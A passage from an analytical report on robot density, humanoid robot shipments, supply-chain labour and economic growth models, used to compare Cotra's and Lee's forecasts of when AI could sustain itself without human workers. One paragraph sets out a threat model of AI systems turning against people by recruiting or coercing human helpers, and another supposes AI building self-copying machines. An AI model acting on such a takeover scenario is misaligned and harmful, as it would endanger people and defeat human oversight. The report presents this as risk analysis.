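| Mexico | under 5,200 | 64 | 156 |
| World | over 600,000 | 152 | 66 |

At 152 robots per 10,000 workers, five million robots imply a manufacturing workforce of about 329 million. That figure excludes the miners, builders and power-line crews that factories depend on.

Robot density depends as much on the number of workers as on the number of robots. Evertiq's *Global robot density in factories have doubled in seven years* gives China 470 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, the third-highest density in the world. The federation now takes its employment figures from China's national economic census, and Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE* lists China at 166 for 2024. China had 2,027,000 robots in use that year, according to China Daily's *China leads global industrial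 robot market with record installations* (2025), so a density of 166 implies 122 million manufacturing workers, while 470 would imply 43 million. The federation calls the world average of 152 a new peak, although it is lower than the 162 it gave for 2023. Densities from different years can't be safely compared unless the federation has recalculated the earlier figures.

Even an accurate robot density can be a misleading measure of automation. A plant with 100 robots and 1,000 workers has a density of 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers. If it replaced half the workers with conveyors, its density would double without any new robots. Many highly automated plants have few robots. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes continuous lines that make nappies or camera film at hundreds of metres a minute.

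Robots are also concentrated in a few industries and jobs. Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took 72 per cent of the robots China installed in 2025. Turkey has 52 robots per 10,000 workers across manufacturing but 374 in the car industry, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. Worldwide, 59 per cent of new robots handle goods or load machines, and another 16 per cent weld or solder. A national average is therefore a poor guide to the typical factory, which may have no robots.

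If each robot replaced four workers because it can run all week, five million robots would do the work of 20 million people, or about 6 per cent of the combined work of people and robots. Most of the automation in Jones and Tonetti's 81 per cent must therefore come from other machines, such as looms, lathes, conveyors and computers. Those machines have already made factories very productive, but people still do the repairs and the jobs between machines.

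### Plants that run with nobody inside

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry sponsored a study of unmanned manufacturing between 1973 and 1976. According to Freitas and Merkle, the planners wanted a factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750 and make some 2,000 different parts, and they listed self-reproduction among its goals. The government followed the study with a seven-year research programme costing 12 billion yen, then about $57 million.

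FANUC opened the best-known plant of this kind in January 1981. Industrial robots in the $38 million plant made other industrial robots, and it ran unattended for one or two of the day's three shifts. FANUC expected to need 100 supervisory staff at first and planned to quadruple output within five years with only 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number. But the plant was an economic failure, and FANUC eventually shut it down.

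FANUC tried again in 1998. In the new plant, a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a vision sensor to find the parts and six force sensors to correct small position errors. The robots could assemble copies of themselves, but only from finished parts. By 2002, FANUC was offering a robot cell that could machine parts unattended for 72 hours.

The time that factories can run unattended has therefore grown from a shift or two to several days, at least for machining. FANUC's factories still need people for some assembly and still buy materials that other people mine and refine.

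Freitas and Merkle collected several other examples from the 1990s and early 2000s. In all of them, people did the work around the edges.

| Plant | Unattended work | Duration | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-tool firm, Leicester | Machining | 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Set up the machines at 6 p.m. and checked them at 9 p.m. |
| Haas Automation, California | Machining parts for machine tools | Most of the second shift | Assembled the machine tools during a single shift |
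| IBM, Texas | Making keyboards | Around the clock, with pauses for maintenance | Supported the machines, delivered materials and collected keyboards |

IBM's plant was the closest a single factory came to full automation, since its machines made keyboards without a human hand touching them. But keyboards are simple, and IBM made them in large numbers. Freitas and Merkle reported in 2004 that people still did most of the work of routing wires, mounting optics and fitting sensors, and that partial automation was cheaper than full automation. Engineers also had to design and debug most robotic assembly processes separately for each product. This fits Drexler's view that design is an expensive bottleneck in automation.

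Predictions of faster progress have a poor record. In 1995, Raj Reddy, who headed Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, predicted that "95% self-replicating systems" would be technologically feasible in twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2015.

Chip plants are more automated than most factories, partly because they have to limit contamination. Freitas and Merkle wrote that such pressures were already pushing chip plants close to 100 per cent automation. Yet if the 2,099 employees of TSMC's planned Texas plant each worked 40 hours a week, with shifts spread evenly over day and night, about 500 would be on site at any moment. The plant would have $6.7 million of equipment for each employee, compared with about $380,000 of investment, not adjusted for inflation, for each supervisor FANUC planned to have in 1981.

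A chip plant can therefore be almost fully automated by one measure and still need hundreds of people on site at midnight. If Lee is right that machines already do most of the routine work there, much of the remaining work is repair. Replacing the people who still carry wafers or load machines would do little to make such a plant self-sufficient.

### Who buys humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are meant for the remaining work because they can in principle use tools and spaces designed for people. Lee treats them as an early indicator. If robotics advanced quickly but produced few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would keep an essential role. In his conversation with Cotra, he also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

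Estimates of how many humanoids makers sold in 2025 range from 7,000 to 18,000. The lowest, from the robotics federation, covers robots over 140 centimetres tall intended for commercial and professional use, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and another research firm, IDC, counted about 18,000 humanoids (CGTN, 2026).

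Firms disagree about what counts as a humanoid robot. Unitree, a Chinese maker of two-legged robots, objects to its rival AgiBot counting models with a human-shaped upper body on wheels, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Like AgiBot, the federation doesn't require a humanoid to have legs.

Humanoid robot shipments have grown very quickly in 2026. The table's first-half figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from the market shares in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

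| Maker | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| All makers | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |

All four of these makers are Chinese. American firms were far behind in 2025, when Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped 150 to 500 robots, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

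Growth this fast is evidence against Lee by his own measure, but how buyers use the robots supports him. In the first half of 2026, 33.6 per cent of the robots went to entertainment, 27 per cent to research and to recording movements for training AI, and 19 per cent to guiding visitors. Only 12.8 per cent went to manufacturing and 4.9 per cent to logistics, which comes to about 3,900 robots. At the 2025 rate, factories install around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

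Smart Analytics Global's count seems to contradict this. The firm puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent of shipments in the same six months, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Most of the gap may come from the "commercial" category, which would include a theme park that rents a dancing robot. The two firms' totals, 19,100 and 22,000, are fairly close.

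Most of the growth in humanoid robots in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. UBTech rose to third place with the help of lifelike models for reception desks and exhibitions. Counterpoint analyst Ethan Qi says humanoids in factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

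Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) that carmakers were among the first industrial customers for humanoids, but in 2026 were still running pilots with single- or double-digit numbers of them per plant. She added that many of the 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work.

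### How well humanoids work

In August 2026, humanoid robots beat human records at 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and in the high jump, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026). Handling soft materials is harder for them than running. In Chinese garment factories, developers are testing whether robots can separate two pieces of fabric. The robots must use enough force to grip the cloth without distorting it, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

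UBTech's Walker S2 factory robot moves parts between stations, stacks boxes and looks for defects. It is only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker, Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. UBTech's target for 2027 is 80 per cent. If it could run all 168 hours of the week at its current productivity, a Walker S2 would do the work of 1.3 to 2.1 people on 40-hour weeks. But someone has to change its hands when it switches tasks, and its joints may not be durable enough to run continuously.

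Some robots do better at a single task. The battery maker CATL has a robot on its production line that fits connectors with more than 99 per cent accuracy and has replaced the people who did this, according to Kommersant's *IFR* (2026). At exactly 99 per cent, 18 per cent of battery packs with 20 connectors would have at least one bad connection, so the robot's value depends on how far its accuracy exceeds 99 per cent and whether it detects its own mistakes. Figure AI reported that several of its robots sorted parcels without operators for about 200 hours, or just over eight days, though the robots may have taken turns.

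AgiBot's robots tell good products from faulty ones on one production line with a 100 per cent success rate, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The first workstation took about four months to set up, but each copy took one to two weeks. At ten days per copy, setting up ten identical stations one after another would take about seven months. Setting up ten stations that each did a different job would take more than three years, at four months each.

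This is some of the best evidence so far that robots can copy skills cheaply, which the answer to the argument about specialists assumes. It also shows the limit of copying, because a self-sufficient system would have thousands of different jobs to set up. Setting up many at once would save time but need more engineers, or AI that could do their work.

Two other accounts suggest that the first set-up remains difficult. In *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), executives say that the robots still struggle when a task requires intuition or a departure from the programmed routine. The robotics federation reports that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. In Cotra's terms, a remotely controlled robot does not contribute to self-sufficiency, although it may show that the robot's body is good enough.

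### What they cost, and what makers have promised

IDC's figures of about 18,000 robots and $440 million in revenue for 2025 imply an average price of roughly $24,000. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's revenue at close to $300 million in the first half of 2026. That is at most about $31,000 for each robot it shipped, since some of the revenue may have come from other sources.

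These prices are close to the $30,000 that Binder assumes for the body of a robot that does as much in an hour as a worker. But many of the robots sold today are small models for shows and research, which pull the average price down. Kommersant cites estimates from April 2025 that a humanoid cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to make, and in some cases millions. The average price is therefore weak evidence that a capable robot would be cheap, though it shows that factories can make motors, joints and frames in roughly human proportions for the price of a car.

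News reports often mix deliveries with plans. In July, AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. It had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September, so reaching even the lower figure would require shipping nearly 26,000 in the last three months, more than all makers combined shipped in the first half of the year. UBTech delivered 500 humanoids in 2025 and aimed to make 10,000 in 2026. It had shipped around 4,200 by September. It also raised its 2026 forecast for the Walker S series, which is meant for factories, to 5,000 from an earlier range of 2,000 to 3,000.

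Tesla said on 21 October 2026 that it had started making its Optimus robot on production lines in Fremont, California. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 but warned that output would rise slowly at first. Tesla has not said how many robots it has made or what they will cost. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) reports that outside customers should receive their first robots towards the end of 2027, and that Tesla's managers consider the hand the hardest part to get right.

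The largest recent plan is mostly for conventional machines. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that Toyota estimates it could need about 400,000 robots from 2028. That is about two-thirds of the number installed worldwide in 2025. Most would replace old equipment or automate ordinary processes. Toyota has not approved a budget or set a period for the spending.

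Deliveries of humanoids for paid factory work are tiny by comparison. If all 3,900 humanoids shipped to manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026 worked around the clock at half a person's speed, they would do the work of about 8,200 people, or one worker for every 40,000 people employed in manufacturing. Most of the robots probably do much less, because they are in pilots.

### From ore to an AI server

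Robot counts cover factories but not the rest of the supply chain. The table follows the production of an AI server from the mine to the data centre. For each stage, it rates how much of the ordinary work is done by machines when nothing has broken down.

| Stage | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mining quartz and metal ores | Partly automated | Lee, in Cotra and Lee, expects robots to leave a last 1 per cent that someone must do at the mine |
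| Refining metals and chemicals | Mostly automated | Freitas and Merkle found unattended running most common in continuous-flow processes |
| Machining metal parts | Mostly automated | Freitas and Merkle describe a FANUC cell that ran for 72 hours |
| Assembling chip-making machines | Mostly manual | ASML has over 44,000 employees and sold 327 lithography machines in 2025 |
| Building a chip plant | Mostly manual | TSMC expects to need an average of 9,841 construction workers for three years in Texas |
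| Processing wafers | Mostly automated | Freitas and Merkle put the trend in chip plants at close to 100 per cent |
| Placing components on circuit boards | Mostly automated | Freitas and Merkle name it as a job that machines do well |
| Assembling and wiring servers | Partly automated | Wiring was largely manual in 2004, but Kommersant reports that a robot now fits connectors at CATL |
| Connecting power and data cables | Mostly manual | Lee, in Cotra and Lee, mentions telephone poles and crawl spaces |

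The ratings are rough. Those that rely on Freitas and Merkle describe factories of about 2004, so they probably understate what machines do now. ASML had 135 employees for each machine it sold in 2025, but that figure includes researchers, sales staff and the engineers who service machines at customers' plants.

Machines do most of the work where a plant repeats the same operation under one roof. People do most of the building, installing and connecting, and nearly all the repairs.

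A growing system would need much more construction, which is manual work, than today's economy does. TSMC's Texas plant would take about 29,500 worker-years to build and 2,099 a year to run. If the plant lasted 30 years, replacing it would take an average of about 1,000 worker-years a year, half as many as running it. But if the number of such plants doubled every year, builders would have to add a new plant each year for every existing one, and construction would take 14 times as much labour as operation. A measure of automation based on how plants run today would leave out most of the work in an economy that grew that fast.

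### How many people sustain today's AI

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, but this figure is not based on a count. She calls for a map of the supply chain, which would show how many bodies, machines and power stations an AI population of millions requires, and how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. A first step would be to find out how automated TSMC and the main steps of power production are.

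The robotics federation's figures are not enough to answer her question. They cover only factories, and they show where the robots are but not which people the production chain could do without.

A rough calculation suggests that her guess is at least the right order of magnitude. Chips accounted for about 0.57 per cent of world output in 2022. If chip production and its suppliers also employed 0.57 per cent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, that would be about 20 million people. The number is lower if we count only the chips used for AI, and lower again because chip workers are better paid than most, so the same spending employs fewer of them. Including data centres and power stations raises it.

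This method counts shared workers in proportion to spending, but Cotra's question is about who is indispensable. If 2 per cent of a mine's copper goes into AI hardware, the method counts 2 per cent of its miners. The mine might still need half its staff to produce that 2 per cent, because someone has to run the pumps, the crusher and the power supply whatever the output. The number of indispensable people in the chain might therefore be larger than 20 million. It might also be smaller, since an AI population that had to economise could close most of the mines.

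Cotra cares about the exact number because AI systems could turn against people. A system that needs only a thousand human helpers might find that many who were willing or could be coerced, which is much less likely for a system that needs a million. The number is probably still in the millions at least, since people do most of the construction, installation and repair in the chain, and only a few thousand humanoid robots a year have gone into factories and warehouses.

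## How fast robot-run production could be built

Robots that could do all the work people now do in mines, power stations and chip plants could expand production only if an economy also built more of these facilities, which cost far more than the robots. How soon robots run everything therefore depends on when good enough robots exist and how fast an economy can then add both robots and facilities.

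### The capital behind production

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the $34 trillion of productive capital in Binder's US data includes $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of public power companies. Structures make up about 49 per cent of the capital that industry needs, and the rest is machinery, vehicles and other equipment.

Robots would add little to the $34 trillion of existing capital, which comes to about $227,000 for each of roughly 150 million US workers. At Binder's prices, the robot body and computing needed to replace one manual worker cost about $10,800. Even if all 150 million did manual work, replacing them would cost $1.6 trillion, less than 5 per cent of the existing capital. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the total would be $16 trillion, nearly half the value of the existing capital, which is why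 Binder's growth rate falls so far in his tenfold case.

### A formula for the changeover

Suppose investors divert a share *s* of an economy's yearly output *Y* to a fully automated sector that starts with nothing. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows at the maximum growth rate *g*, on top of what the investors add each year:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

After *t* years, the sector has capital of

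*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^*gt* − 1)

If the rest of the economy stays the same size, total output has doubled once the automated sector also makes *Y* a year. With *k* dollars of capital per dollar of output, that takes capital of *kY*. Setting *K* equal to *kY* gives the time to the first doubling:

*T* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g*

The table gives *T* for an economy with *k* = 2.

| Growth rate of the automated sector (*g*) | 13% of output diverted | 1% diverted | 0.1% diverted |
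|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.8 years | 13.7 years | 21.3 years |
| 0.6 | 3.9 years | 8.0 years | 11.8 years |
| 1.2 | 2.5 years | 4.6 years | 6.5 years |

The share diverted has surprisingly little effect on when the doubling happens. At a growth rate of 0.6, investing a tenth as much delays it by only about four years, because the sector grows tenfold by itself in that time. Halving the growth rate delays it more, especially when the initial investment is small.

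Binder gets about five years if investors divert 13 per cent of output and about twelve if they divert 0.1 per cent. A *k* of 3 and a growth rate of 0.6 give similar results, 4.5 and 12.5 years, which suggests that his figures describe an economy with more capital per dollar of output. He takes 13 per cent as a rough upper limit because that is the share of US output that goes into structures, equipment and housing. This limit is generous, since most of that spending replaces things that have worn out. If investors could divert only 3 per cent, the first doubling would take 6.2 years with *k* = 2.

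The formula works for a sector of any size because the sector can buy what it lacks from the existing economy. A sector with 0.1 per cent of US output, or about $30 billion a year, would spend its whole first-year budget building a single 2-nanometre chip plant, so it would buy chips instead. Minimum size is therefore not a problem during the changeover as long as people keep the older plants running, and the automated sector could become very large before it could survive alone.

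### Why electricity grows last

An economy also has to change what it makes, which the formula leaves out. Binder modelled this changeover for 71 industries, with a planner who decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. The model holds consumption and net exports at their present level. Over a long enough period, the fastest route to any final mix of goods is to shift towards the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there, and switch to the desired goods at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey can save time by going out of the way to reach a motorway.

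Machinery and metals output doubles within months, because these industries are such a small part of the US economy that a modest shift of resources enlarges them greatly. Electricity and other utilities take longest to grow, since they are already a large industry and need a lot of capital per dollar of output. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else uses energy. The table shows how long after full automation utility output reaches each multiple of its starting level.

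| Utilities output | Free labour, present running hours | Priced labour, present running hours | Priced labour, plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The cost of robots delays the first doubling by only about two months, while longer running hours bring it forward by almost two years. Much of the early gain would come from using existing plants at night and at weekends, before any new ones were finished.

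Scrapping or converting old buildings would help much less. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of it is houses, shops, offices and hospitals. People still use them, and a house contains little that a steelworks needs. In Binder's model, reuse saves a few months at most, even if builders recover an unrealistically large share of the materials.

The planner is the least realistic part of the model. In a market, investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Factories might hire more people during the boom. Households might consume less than they do now, contrary to the model's assumption, if robot-makers could pay more for the same steel and electricity. The model also starts with mature automation and flawless planning, which makes the changeover look too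 fast. But industry might already have shifted towards making machinery by the time AI could run everything, which would shorten it.

### How construction lags slow growth

So far, every new plant has started producing at once. With a construction lag of *L* years, the machines that start work today come from the output of *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^*gL*. If the economy would grow at a rate *r* without the lag, it actually grows at the rate *g* that satisfies

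*g* = *r*e^(−*gL*)

The table applies this to two one-product economies, one of which would grow twice as fast as the other without a lag.

| Construction lag | Doubling time if *r* = 0.6 | Doubling time if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |

Better production methods help less when building is slow. Doubling *r* halves the doubling time if there is no lag, but shortens it by only about a third if the lag is two years. Doubling times of a few months, such as those Binder estimates for improved methods, are therefore impossible unless building also becomes much faster.

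In the full US model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with plants running around the clock, a one-year lag for structures and a five-week lag for equipment lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59 per year. With a two-year lag for structures, the rate falls to 0.48, a doubling every 17 months. The effective lag is only about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, the first steel goes in a year before the factory opens, but the last machines go in just before it opens.

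Lags do more harm during the changeover because delays add up along the supply chain. A new power station needs turbines, which may need a new turbine factory, which needs new machine tools. The next table shows how many years it takes for the output of utilities to double and then quadruple, for combinations of lags and saving rates, with plants running around the clock.

| Share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
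|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, to double | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 50%, to quadruple | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| 30%, to double | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 30%, to quadruple | 6.6 | 8.5 | over 10 |

Saving more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make machinery and buildings cannot expand any faster. Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for an economy with robot builders. In his latest summary, he expects electricity to double in about four years and again in another two.

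### How long plants take to build today

Factories now take much longer to build than Binder's robot builders would need. US manufacturing projects worth $100 million or more that were completed in 2024 and 2025 took an average of 27.7 months from start to completion, according to the Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction*. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) found that about 635 new chip plants built around the world between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production.

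The available figures for power stations are planning assumptions. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) assumed that a new coal plant would take four years in its *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2012*. Its *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* used 2030 as the first year in which every type of power station it compared could feasibly enter service.

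| Project | Months |
|---|---|
| US manufacturing project, $5 million to $10 million | 12 |
| US manufacturing project, $10 million to $100 million | 18 |
| US manufacturing project, $100 million or more | 28 |
| Chip plant, Taiwan, 2010–2020 | 21 |
| Chip plant, China, 2010–2020 | 22 |
| Chip plant, United States, 2010–2020 | 30 |
| US coal plant (2012 assumption) | 48 |

Small factories take less time to build than large ones, which favours a small industrial core. Chip plants are an exception. China's largest chip plants, those that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took an average of 655 days to build, slightly less than the world average for chip plants of all sizes.

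At present US building speeds, a large factory's structures would have an effective lag of about 14 months. If the lag for equipment were one to six months, the average for all capital would be roughly seven to ten months. In Binder's model, electricity would then take about five years to double if the economy saved half its output, compared with 4.3 years at his half-year lag. Slow building alone would delay the changeover by about a year.

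That estimate may be too low for electricity, because Binder assumes the same lag for every industry. A coal plant that took four years to build would have an effective lag of two years, at least four times what he considers realistic. Solar farms are quicker to build, but Binder's figures show that an economy relying on solar panels and batteries would grow more slowly for other reasons.

Part of the delay is legal. Semiconductor Digest cites an industry estimate that a US chip plant takes 38 months from permits and design to the first wafers, while one very large plant in Taiwan took about 20. The time needed to build a US chip plant also rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, which VerWey blames partly on permitting rules. Binder argues that regulation could delay an industrial explosion but would struggle to stop it, because investors would move to whichever state or country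 allowed it. This argument is more convincing for steelworks and robot factories than for lithography optics, where the only supplier is in Germany.

Chip production could still limit growth in the rest of the economy. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that leading-edge chip production might become the bottleneck only around the fourth doubling, when the economy was 16 times its present size. Binder's 71 industries are too broad to test this. At the growth ASML expects for 2026, its sales would take three and a half to seven years to double. If production of lithography machines grew at that pace, an economy that doubled every year would have to use far fewer advanced chips per dollar of output or rely on older ones.

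### Wartime surges

Factories have sometimes increased output much faster than they ordinarily do. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared production before and after a sudden rise in demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
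| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7 times |

US fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would have risen 22-fold in three years. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but it started from almost nothing, and the industry still took four years to build with massive government funding.

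Much of the labour and floor space that American industry used existed before the surge began. The Depression had left millions of people out of work, and car companies turned over whole factories to making tanks and aircraft. Fighter production also took aluminium, machine tools and engineers from other products, so it could grow much faster than the economy as a whole.

An industry can double in months while it is small, as machinery does in Binder's model, because the rest of the economy supplies it. The wartime record is good evidence that robot production could grow that fast, but much weaker evidence that a whole economy could double every year, because steel, electricity and construction would all have to expand together.

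### How many robots factories could make

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought. Denain and Rivière found that the yearly output of robotic arms doubles about every eight years. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but they distrust this trend because the numbers are tiny and few buyers use the robots for productive work.

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand then surges. In their scenario, humans still run the factories, and no robots help to build robots. If output accelerated as it did in past surges, makers would be producing 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. After checking factories and parts, Denain and Rivière lower this estimate, considering 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible.

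Factory space is the easier of the two problems. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. An existing American car plant, however, can switch to a new product in six to ten months.

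The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The study's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for at most 500,000 robots if no other industry bought any. A surge in demand might raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Binder cites this range in support of his model, but it accounts only for the supply of reducers. Robots with more dexterous hands would need more reducers, perhaps three times as many each.

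Humanoid output is close to the path the study assumes, which would reach about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. Makers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 64,000 a year. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

On the study's plausible path, with one more doubling in 2031, there would be roughly 15 million humanoids four years after the surge began. On the path it calls clearly achievable, there would be 5 or 6 million. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots at the same stage. Human-run factories might therefore fall somewhat short of what the model requires, but robots that helped build robots could make up the difference.

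Other estimates are far higher. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, calculated that the world's car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. These factories produce 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. Half of that capacity by weight would make 840 million 80-kilogram robots a year.

Weight is a poor measure of what a car factory could make. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, and a car factory about 0.1 cars. At those rates, the world's car factories could make only about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. A billion humanoids would also need more than a thousand times the current output of precision reducers. Todd acknowledges that some other component might become the bottleneck.

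Todd expects growth to take much longer if robot makers cannot use car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year. He guesses that very advanced AI could make this growth two to ten times faster than past scale-ups, but he does not derive that range from evidence.

Robot makers' plans deserve less weight than any of these estimates. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Tesla shipped at most 500 in 2025.

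### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Her forecast depends on companies automating physical and mental work at the same time, and on AI becoming much more intelligent. She also thinks superintelligent AI could bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability.

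Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years. In his conversation with Cotra, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a human to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

That part of Lee's forecast is not especially pessimistic. The next table shows how long makers would take to build various numbers of robots, starting from the 2026 rate of 64,000 humanoids a year and assuming none wear out.

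| Robots built | Output doubles every 9 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 10 million | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| 100 million | 8 years | 10 years | 18 years |
| 1 billion | 10 years | 13 years | 25 years |

Lee's figure of 10 to 20 years for the first 100 million robots therefore works out to doubling every one to two years. This is slower than the growth of humanoid output in 2026, but much faster than the growth of industrial robots.

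Cotra expects an AI civilisation of reasonable size to need millions of robot bodies. If output doubled once a year, building 10 million would take about seven years, leaving three of her ten years for robots to become good enough. Building 100 million at that rate would leave almost no time to improve them. Some robots could start work without waiting for new plants, by taking over existing mines and power stations before the economy had doubled once. If each robot did the work of four people, 10 million could do the work of 40 million, which is within the range of Cotra's guess at how many people sustain AI today.

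If Lee's median is fifty years and the scale-up takes 10 to 20, the same subtraction gives a very different result, a wait of 30 to 40 years for a good enough robot. This estimate is rough, because medians do not add up exactly and his fifty years must also cover obstacles such as unwritten know-how.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for good enough robots | about 3 years | 30 to 40 years |
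| Time to build enough of them | about 7 years | 10 to 20 years |
| Total | 10 years | 50 years |

If Lee accepted a seven-year scale-up but kept his own view of when good enough robots will exist, his median would fall only to 37–47 years. If he instead accepted that such robots were three years away but kept his own view of the scale-up, it would fall to 13–23 years. Disagreement about when capable and durable robots will exist therefore accounts for at least two-thirds of the gap between the two forecasts, and disagreement about how fast factories could make them accounts for the rest.

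Their conversation supports this. When Cotra asked whether one should extrapolate a steady yearly doubling of robots as good as human bodies, Lee agreed that growth becomes very predictable once manufacturing has taken off. He doubts whether robots will be durable and easy to repair. Wear would directly slow the scale-up only a little. If output doubled every year and robots lasted two years on average, makers would reach any given number in use about nine months later than if robots never wore out. Lee worries that nobody would buy robots that kept breaking down, so the growth would never start.

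Binder's model starts after this disagreement is resolved. Binder writes that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter compared with that uncertainty. He expects capable robots to follow soon after such AI, because he thinks the hardware is already good enough. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities needed within ten years, but he expects the robot bodies to take decades longer. His estimate of 10 to 20 years for the scale-up starts only once a robot can do the full range of human physical work, which none of the humanoids shipped so far can do.
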